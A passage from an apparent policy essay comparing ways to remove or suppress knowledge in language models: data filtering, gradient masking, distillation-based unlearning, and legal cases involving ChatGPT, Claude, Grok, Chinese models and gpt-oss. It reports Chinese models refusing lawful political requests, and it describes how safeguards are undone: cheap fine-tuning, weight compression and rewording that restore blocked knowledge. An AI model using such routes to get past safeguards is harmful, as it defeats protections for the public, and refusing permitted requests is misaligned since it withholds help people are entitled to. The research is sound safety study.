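O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The training data came to 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and predicts. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Another language model had compiled the list from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and stayed in.
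2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and discarded those it rated as too close to the subject.

The classifier only had to check the small share of documents that the blocklist caught, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The team also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which discarded every document the blocklist caught, more than 8% of the total.

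The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Their knowledge of dangerous biology was harder to measure, because a model can beat chance on the WMDP questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that didn't show the options. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

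The team then fine-tuned the models on text about the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times longer than models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology gives better evidence of what was left in the weights. When the team did this, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change. Other models had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on a topic. They quickly recovered the knowledge after the same fine-tuning, so it must still have been in their weights.

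However, a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering protected against more attacks than either did alone. But every defence failed when the team fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract together.

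Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one in each pair on the full data and the other on data without documents that a classifier had flagged as helpful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores on harmless science, code and prose didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons that the result is a poor guide to how filtering would affect a stronger one, and the team left testing resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

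Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. A process rule requiring developers to use whichever filter scored best in advance tests would have led Anthropic to choose the wrong one.

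Both teams discarded whole documents, which loses useful text if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, but had no visible effect on less related subjects.

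### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing time. Their experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins, which made the models worse at predicting such proteins but left their other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing virus families then restored nearly all of the lost performance for at most about $80.

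O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the real obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That seems plausible for weapons, but it doesn't apply to the protein models, because scientists publish viral sequences in open databases.

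Other experiments suggest much weaker resistance. In *DETER*, a model with about a billion weights, trained on filtered data, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When training also suppressed medical knowledge, the model needed 2.1 million tokens. I think these numbers are so far below 305 million partly because the studies measured different things.

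*DETER* tested how well a model predicts medical prose, and a model can get better at that by learning the vocabulary and layout of medical papers before it learns many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer factual questions.

Whether it matters that removed material can easily be restored depends on the law's purpose in having it removed. Somebody who fine-tunes a filtered model on a Harry Potter novel already has the novel and has made a new copy of it, which the developer's model didn't contain. A customer who teaches the chatbot that Verrin is a fraudster is the source of the lie. So for copyright and personal data, training a model without the material serves the law's purpose, even if anyone could teach it again in an afternoon. Weapons knowledge puts the public at risk no matter who teaches it to the model, so filtering the training data of an open-weight model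 only makes misuse harder.

### Weights that a developer can delete

Filtering works only if the developer finds the relevant documents. A technique called gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more forgiving. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject.
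2. When the model trains on a document labelled as unwanted, the program adjusts only the reserved weights.
3. When it trains on a document labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. Documents without a clear label can change any of the weights.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This mostly works even when some documents on the unwanted subject are unlabelled, because once the reserved weights have specialised, those documents tend to change the reserved weights most. In one test, the team trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish ability. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after the removal the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it.

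The team also removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore that knowledge, compared with 50 for RMU, one of the unlearning methods that had failed in earlier tests. It also took 350 steps after strict filtering, but the filter had discarded the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment too. Masking made training about 5 or 6% less efficient, so the developer would need that much more computing power to reach the same general ability.

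In July 2026, a larger successor, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), tested a design called GRAM in models with up to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and a developer can switch the modules on and off in any combination. For example, the developer could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. In the paper's main comparison, filtering took five runs and GRAM took one.

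With complete labels, GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did, and fine-tuning on a small sample restored about as little. GRAM did better than filtering when half the labels were missing. In that case, with its modules off, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is general English, which helps explain why even the lower figure is 60%. Roland and colleagues haven't tested GRAM on the largest commercial models, or checked whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would blur the separation.

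Researchers have started to apply the same idea to behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments that route unwanted behaviour into small add-ons to existing models of up to 32 billion weights. The original weights stay frozen, which matters for developers who can't start from scratch.

A module that is switched off but kept on the company's server is hard to classify legally, because the company still holds the knowledge and can restore it at once, much as it could by lifting a filter. Deleting the module removes whatever it contained. A music company under an order like the one against Suno could delete a module of songs and keep the rest of its model, but only if it had set up the module before training.

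### Copying a model into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether a capability is gone once a model's outputs no longer show it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A regulator who tested only outputs could not have told them apart at this point. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

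A model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs, however, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggests that developers could remove knowledge from an existing model by suppressing it with ordinary unlearning, then training a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learns the visible behaviour but little of the knowledge that the suppression was hiding.

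Training a fresh copy is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model and repairing it, a method they call UNDO. The repair starts from the weights

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy. A higher α gives more thorough removal but a longer repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

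Those results come from very small models and simple targets, such as Korean or multiplication. On Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, UNDO made dangerous knowledge slower to return but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by almost 5%. The researchers suspect that they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the model. A large developer could afford more repair. Many developers already distil big models into cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

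Distillation might satisfy a rule about recoverability but still break a rule about training data. In these experiments, the new model learned by copying the old model's outputs on the original training text, including the Korean text. A developer that used this method for Verrin could end up processing the three false pages again to remove their content from the model.

### Where removal runs out

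Harmful and useful knowledge often come from the same documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Discarding the other 56% didn't affect results on general tests, though a working biologist might notice the missing knowledge. In some subjects, the harmful and the useful may be impossible to separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, which draw on closely related skills.

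Knowledge also comes from unexpected documents. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English pages, which a filter for French documents would miss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but acknowledges that nobody can yet say reliably which training documents produce which abilities.

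Some behaviour doesn't depend on particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on more. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. An invented murder story like the one about Holmen is probably a tendency of this kind, since it comes from a general ability to write plausible biographies.

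Verrin's record is a precise fact, but these experiments removed whole subjects or languages. Missing a few documents makes little difference at that scale. If only three pages mention his record and a filter misses one, it has missed a third of the evidence. Roland and colleagues mention a method by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts so that they can be deleted later. This is closer to what Verrin needs, but its developers have tested it at only one model size.

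Deletion requests also keep arriving after training ends. A developer that handled them in monthly batches would need 12 full training runs a year, or the equivalent of about seven to ten with UNDO at its strongest setting. Even with UNDO, most developers would probably make people wait for the next planned run.

Finally, a chatbot that searches the web can find what its developer removed from the model. If the three pages about Verrin are still online, even a perfectly retrained model could read them and repeat the claim. To prevent this, the developer would have to block those pages or filter the answer, so it would still have to pay for suppression after removing the claim from the weights.

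### Comparing the methods

The studies used different models, subjects and attacks, so the figures below are only a rough guide to how the methods rank.

| Method | Extra cost | Side effects | How easily the knowledge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Very low | Can block harmless answers | At once, if someone lifts the filter |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | Low | Can damage related abilities | 50 steps in Shilov and colleagues' test |
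| Document filtering | Under 1% of training, plus a new run if the model already exists | Discards harmless documents | From 100,000 tokens (*DETER*) to 305 million (*Deep Ignorance*) |
| Token filtering | A small fraction of training, plus a new run if the model already exists | Slight loss in neighbouring subjects | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Filtering with suppression during training (*DETER*) | Additional training steps | Some loss in neighbouring subjects | 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone |
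| Selective Gradient Masking | About 5–6% more training | Slightly weaker general ability | 350 steps, against 50 for RMU |
| GRAM | One run, with a somewhat larger model | Small on the subjects it keeps | About as hard as after filtering |
| Distillation with UNDO | 60–80% of retraining at its strongest | Almost 5% lower general score on Gemma-2-2B | About as hard as after filtering, in small models |

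In the small cost model, removal cost ten times as much as suppression. These experiments suggest that the real ratio depends mostly on when the developer decides to remove a subject. Before training, the developer can filter the subject out of the data or reserve weights for it, for a few per cent of the training budget. After training, the cheapest method here that is nearly as resistant as filtering costs more than half as much as training the model again.

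## Do developers choose suppression because of the law?

Removal is affordable for a developer that plans ahead, yet many developers still rely mainly on filters and refusal training. The law could be responsible, either by leading developers to suppress outputs they would otherwise have left alone or by leading them to suppress material they would otherwise have removed. Several companies blocked an output soon after a legal threat, which is good evidence that the first happens. We have very little evidence for the second because outsiders rarely learn whether a company considered removal.

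### Names that ChatGPT refused to say

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

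Hood's case has the clearest timeline. He was an Australian mayor who had blown the whistle on bribery at Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank, where he had once worked. ChatGPT's output falsely included him among the people found guilty. On 5 April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he had threatened to sue for defamation. His lawyers had given OpenAI 28 days to act, and the dispute ended that month when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, the block on his name became known about a month after his threat.

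Legal threats are a less certain explanation for the rest of the list. Benj Edwards, who covered the story for Ars Technica, traced all the names to a filter that OpenAI created after settling with Hood. Techdirt objected that he was speculating, and he replied in the comments that he was not. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, then that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly in 2023 that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* confirmed that Zittrain's name also ended conversations, but there was no obvious dispute to explain it.

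OpenAI doesn't seem to have removed anything from its models. Willison pointed out that the names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models, so the filter applied only to the consumer app. Anyone who built a product on the API could still get false claims about Hood.

Removal would have been a poor remedy for Hood. He had worked at the company, and accurate news reports connected his name with the scandal. ChatGPT had apparently confused the whistleblower with the culprits, so, as with Holmen, there may have been no false page to delete. OpenAI would have had to remove true reports about Hood and retrain the model within 28 days, and the new model might still have got the story wrong. OpenAI acted because of the threat, but it would probably have chosen a filter under almost any law.

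### Claude and the song lyrics

The dispute between Anthropic and eight music publishers comes closer to a direct choice between suppression and removal, because the publishers asked for both. They sued in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their lyrics. In August 2024 they asked the court to order Anthropic to keep the lyrics out of Claude's answers and to stop using unauthorised copies to train future models.

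Anthropic made concessions on outputs but not on training. In an agreement of 30 December 2024, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024), it promised to maintain its guardrails against infringing lyrics and apply them to new models. Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement a few days later, according to PPC Land. The two sides "continue to dispute" the publishers' demand about training, according to a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, and Lee refused that demand in March 2025.

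The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit produced the guardrails. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Anthropic had already put them in place before it signed the agreement. It may have done so because of the lawsuit, which was then 14 months old, or because it never wanted Claude to recite lyrics. Universal Music told Music Business Worldwide that the agreement effectively acknowledged the merits of the publishers' claims about outputs. Anthropic told PYMNTS that signing was consistent with its existing priorities. Each company had an interest in its own version. The agreement did stop Anthropic from weakening the guardrails whenever it liked, and it let the publishers go back to the judge if the guardrails failed.

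Anthropic's refusal to give up the lyrics as training data is easier to explain by the law. If it had agreed, the publishers of every other kind of text could have asked for the same, and its argument that training is fair use would have looked weaker. Guardrails carried neither risk, but they didn't end the case. In October 2025 Lee let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic had knowingly allowed users to obtain lyrics and had profited from it, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains.

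### Grok's limits stop at the border

In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and of children. The company first responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the prime minister told Parliament two days later that he understood X was acting to comply fully with British law.

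X announced new limits the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it would block users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", the broadcaster DW reported.

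That phrase is the best evidence in any of these cases that the law shaped a developer's choice. Public anger can't easily explain the second limit, because a company worried only about its reputation would have no reason to switch off a feature in one country but not in another where people found the pictures just as offensive. Musk had said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state. A developer can switch a feature off country by country only by suppressing it.

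The anger may still explain the editing ban, which X presented as applying to all users. Both limits also had gaps at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the changes covered the Grok account's public posts but not the separate Grok assistant on X. It added that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. TechSpot (2026) also mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to get round. Ofcom continued its investigation. Nothing in X's statements suggests that xAI changed what the model had learned.

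### China as a natural experiment

China's rules on AI outputs come closest to a natural experiment, in which a rule applies to one group but not to a similar one, without researchers having arranged it. Since 15 August 2023, providers of public chatbots in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that might, for example, incite separatism. Regulators test the chatbots' answers. American and European developers face nothing comparable.

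Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

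Chinese models might behave this way for reasons other than the law, so Pan and Xu looked for signs of those reasons:

- If Chinese developers simply built more cautious or less capable models, they should refuse more questions of every kind. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.
- If the cause lay in Chinese training text, which decades of censorship have shaped, the models should refuse more in Chinese than in English. They did, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models.
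- If the 2023 rules were responsible, older Chinese models should refuse less. ChatGLM, which was based on a version released before the rules took effect, refused the least of the four.

The last result rests on a single model, ChatGLM, and would otherwise be the most persuasive. ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which could explain its openness. The language test isn't decisive either, because a model can carry over into English what it learned from Chinese text. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

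There is some direct evidence of regulators' influence. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese internet regulator's report on its campaign from April to July 2025. According to the report, companies including 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content, while BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. The regulator had an incentive to make its campaign sound effective, but if the report is accurate, official pressure led some companies to suppress more and at least one to keep material out of its training data.

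In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. The models refused calls to mobilise people much more often than expressions of opinion, even when the proposed activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

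A generally overcautious model would not behave like this, so the refusals very probably reflect Chinese political concerns. It is less clear whether those concerns reached the models through the law, the training data or the developers' own caution. Liu and colleagues say their design can't identify the effect of regulation. They also found that four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. No American law requires developers to refuse requests about a petition in Shanghai, so a model can develop at least some of this pattern without legal pressure in its developer's own country.

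### Where the suppression sits

The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If developers suppressed answers only to satisfy those rules, we would expect their public chatbots to suppress more than their downloadable models. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in one of the two main models it examined.

Researchers collected 10,030 questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that DeepSeek's R1 evaded but that three American models had not flagged as unsafe. When they ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B on their own computers, it clearly refused only 13 of these questions. The same model was much stricter on its official website, so Alibaba had apparently added suppression outside the model for the service the law covers.

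R1 is different because the censorship is in its published weights, so it also affects users to whom the Chinese rules don't apply. About 97% of its evasive answers were stock statements praising China or its government's position, and the rest were refusals. DeepSeek also used filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audit that sent 646 politically sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's own API, which sometimes returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk".

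The Chinese standard that took effect in November 2025 is a possible reason to put suppression in the weights, because it tests a model's raw answers before any filter. But DeepSeek released R1 ten months earlier. It may have been preparing for such tests, or may have found it easier to train one model for everyone. DeepSeek also did not treat all its models alike. It made six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, and when Naseh and colleagues asked them the same questions, at most 0.3% of the answers were censored. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) does report a range of forbidden political topics in one of those six, found with a method that searches for refusals. Even so, a legal duty to censor every published model would probably have produced more consistent results.

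### What the censored models still know

If Chinese censorship of AI models worked mainly by keeping facts out of training data, the models would lack those facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this with 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include, then counted how many appeared in the models' answers.

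One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion weights, mentioned 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, it mentioned 73%. That training couldn't have taught it what happened in Tiananmen Square, so the information must already have been in the weights. The researchers had chosen questions that Qwen3 models answered badly, so 26% is not a typical score, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that the weights held far more of the facts than the model normally mentioned.

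Larger models, including a version of R1, also gave much more accurate answers when the researchers presented the questions differently. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer nearly 98% of the questions it had evaded, without altering its weights. They also found that R1 would summarise and translate articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, with no sign of censorship. DeepSeek seems to have trained R1 to avoid certain questions without trying to make it ignorant of their subjects.

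This is what the Chinese tests would lead a developer to do, since a model that avoids Chinese politics altogether fails them too. But that doesn't prove the rules caused it, because a Chinese company that wanted to avoid trouble and sell a well-informed model abroad might have done the same under much vaguer rules.

### Undoing the censorship, mostly

The American company Perplexity had the opposite incentive, since it sells an AI search service to people who expect answers. In early 2025 it published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to discuss censored topics. Perplexity says on its *R1 1776* page that the model performs as well as the original at mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues report that the training used 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics, and that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 questions.

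Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare R1 1776's answers to a sample of 600 questions with answers the researchers had coaxed out of the original R1. One model rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judging models make errors too, but the result suggests that Perplexity's training made R1 more likely to answer without always helping it use what it had learned.

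DeepSeek's censorship also survived Perplexity's training, which suppressed it rather than removing it. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 discussed politically sensitive subjects freely at full precision. Compressing it by rounding its weights to 8 bits each undid part of Perplexity's work, and the model refused ten groups of such topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's commercial service had been running a compressed version that was more heavily censored than the one Perplexity had tested. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Earlier experiments had shown that compression can also bring back knowledge a developer tried to make a model unlearn.

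No government had ordered Perplexity to make these changes. It altered the model for commercial reasons and chose further training, the same kind of method DeepSeek had probably used. This is a reason to look beyond the law to explain why developers suppress so much.

### Two cases of removal

Developers don't always choose suppression. The German non-profit behind LAION-5B, the list of image links, had little alternative to deletion because of the law on possessing child abuse images. It withdrew the list and eight months later, in August 2024, published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which left out 2,236 suspect links of the roughly 5.5 billion total.

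But LAION had an easier job than a chatbot developer. It maintained a list and could delete one entry without affecting the others. Child protection organisations also supplied it with records of known images to match against. The case suggests that law can lead to removal when it forbids holding the material and the material is stored in something like a database.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a better test because they are language models. OpenAI filtered some harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. Before publishing the weights, its researchers also checked what a determined user could bring out or add. They fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" capability level in the company's safety policy.

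The law might have played a part. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect three days before the release, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice that calls for such tests. But the European Commission couldn't enforce those duties for another year, and OpenAI's own policy had committed it to assessing such risks well before then. The company had also reused a filter it built for GPT-4o, whose weights it never published. The simplest explanation for the extra fine-tuning tests is that once people have downloaded the weights, OpenAI can't watch what they do, add a new filter or take the model back.

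### Other reasons to suppress

The cases differ a great deal in how quickly the developer had to act.

| Case | Legal pressure | Response | Time taken | What left the model or its data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threat of a defamation suit | Filter on his name | Weeks | Apparently nothing |
| Claude's lyrics | Lawsuit by publishers | Agreement to keep guardrails | 14 months, but the guardrails came earlier | Nothing under the agreement |
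| Grok | Ofcom investigation | Limits on images, partly by country | Two days | Nothing reported |
| Chinese models | Output tests and data rules | Evasive training, filters, some data controls | Ongoing since 2023 | Some data, but much of the knowledge stayed |
| LAION-5B | Possession law | Deletion of links | Eight months | Suspect links, but nothing from existing models |
| gpt-oss | No specific demand | Data filtering and fine-tuning tests | Done before release | Some weapons material |

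The need for speed is probably the strongest alternative to the legal explanation. X could change Grok's limits within two days, but no company can collect new data and train a large model in that time. Any developer that wants to stop an embarrassing or harmful output immediately will suppress it, whether it is worried about legal liability, bad press or the harm itself. The two explanations overlap, though, because legal deadlines are often too short for retraining a model. Hood's lawyers set a deadline of 28 days, and the GDPR normally allows a month. A company might suppress the behaviour in the first week and remove it later, but none of the disputes over outputs gave it a strong reason to do so.

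Suppression also takes very little training. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 examples of censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. The method was not precise, because the model also began to censor other sensitive subjects. A developer that can change a model's behaviour with 30 examples has a reason to prefer that to a new training run even without a legal incentive.

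A developer can reverse suppression if it makes a mistake. OpenAI said it had blocked the name "David Mayer" in error, and it fixed this by unblocking the name. If it had instead trained a model without any page that mentioned a David Mayer, it would have had to put the pages back and train again. Being able to reverse a mistake matters most when a company is responding to complaints it hasn't had time to check, since some of them will be wrong.

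Companies also want to keep some knowledge available to selected customers. A virologist developing a vaccine may ask similar questions to a person planning an attack, and a security engineer may ask similar questions to a criminal hacker. Under a trusted-access programme, a developer verifies a customer's identity and work, then relaxes some safeguards for them. Anthropic exempts some users from the filters that block questions about dangerous biology. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity do security work that its safeguards might otherwise interrupt. If these companies had removed the knowledge from their only model, they could not offer it to these customers.

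This is a good reason to keep virology in a model, but it doesn't apply to most of the material in the legal disputes. For example, no vetted professionals need ChatGPT to say that Hood took part in bribery. The reason may soon stop justifying suppression for virology too, if switchable modules like GRAM's work in the largest models.

Finally, suppression sometimes works better than removal, as it probably did for Hood. It could also stop Grok's users from making images that undress real people, while leaving the model able to draw bodies and clothes in general. Developers would often choose suppression for those problems even if the law treated the two methods the same.

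### How someone could isolate the law's effect

No study yet isolates the effect of law on whether developers suppress or remove model behaviour. Research on Chinese models comes closest, but it mostly measures how much they refuse. Those measurements can't show whether a developer chose suppression over removal or over doing nothing. Researchers also can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of everything else that Chinese developers share. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that state-coordinated media can influence models through their training data, even when the state doesn't regulate the company that makes them. A Chinese model's answers could therefore reflect government policy even if the 2023 rules hadn't influenced its developer.

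A better study would follow the same developers over time. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their models' weights, so researchers could compare versions released before and after China's raw-answer standard took effect in November 2025, along with foreign models from the same months. They would ask every model the same questions, fine-tune it on unrelated material, and ask again. If the standard led developers to suppress more, the Chinese models' answers before fine-tuning would become more evasive from one release to the next, while their answers after fine-tuning would stay informative. If it led developers to remove more, the answers after fine-tuning would get worse too. Comparison with the foreign models would show how much of either change was also happening outside China.

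Even that wouldn't reveal what a developer would have done under a different kind of rule, but internal documents might. In Bartz, the plaintiffs obtained a remark by Anthropic staff about how much the models memorised. A budget or an email could show that engineers proposed removing something and that lawyers told them a filter would be enough. No such document has become public in any of these cases.

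## What kind of rule would reward removal where removal matters?

A rule that rewarded removal everywhere would leave some people worse off. ChatGPT was falsely calling Brian Hood a criminal, and he needed it to stop within weeks. A filter stopped it, while a retrained model might have repeated the mistake. Lawmakers first have to work out which problems suppression solves, then write a rule for the rest that developers can't satisfy with a better filter.

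### When suppression is enough

There is a good case for rules about outputs. Verrin loses a job because an employer reads a chatbot's output calling him a fraudster, not because of the model's weights. Anyone with an account can check what a chatbot says, at least roughly, but hardly anyone can examine its weights. A rule about outputs also lets developers choose the method. If a law in 2024 had required machine unlearning by name, developers would have had to use techniques that researchers could largely reverse that year with ten training examples.

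Sometimes there is nothing to remove. Cooper and colleagues describe a model that infers a person's illness from details the user types in and from what it learned about similar people, who had agreed to the use of their data. The training data contain no record of that person's health, so suppression may be the better remedy.

Suppression is probably enough if four conditions hold:

1. The harm happens only when somebody receives the output.
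2. The developer controls every copy of the model for as long as people use it.
3. The suppression survives rewording, compression and whatever else ordinary users and customers do.
4. Somebody other than the developer can check that it works.

A filter on Verrin's name could meet all four conditions if the chatbot runs only on the company's servers. Publishing the weights breaks the second condition, and so does theft. A stolen model that repeats the lie about Verrin will probably do him little further harm, but one that knows virology could be dangerous. Customer fine-tuning threatens the third condition, as when training on Murakami's novels restored a model's ability to reproduce other authors' books. The developer still runs the fine-tuned model, so a lawmaker could apply the output rule to customised versions as well and make the developer test them.

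The first condition fails when using or holding the material is itself the wrong. Images of child abuse are the clearest example. Cooper and colleagues also give the example of personal data that a company used without consent, where stopping the outputs may not address the complaint at all.

These failures call for different rules. For abuse images, private data and perhaps songs, the aim is to keep particular material out of a particular model, while for weapons it is to stop dangerous people from gaining an ability by any route.

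### Liability for what other people do to a model

In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have made developers responsible for altered copies of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its "derivatives" from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

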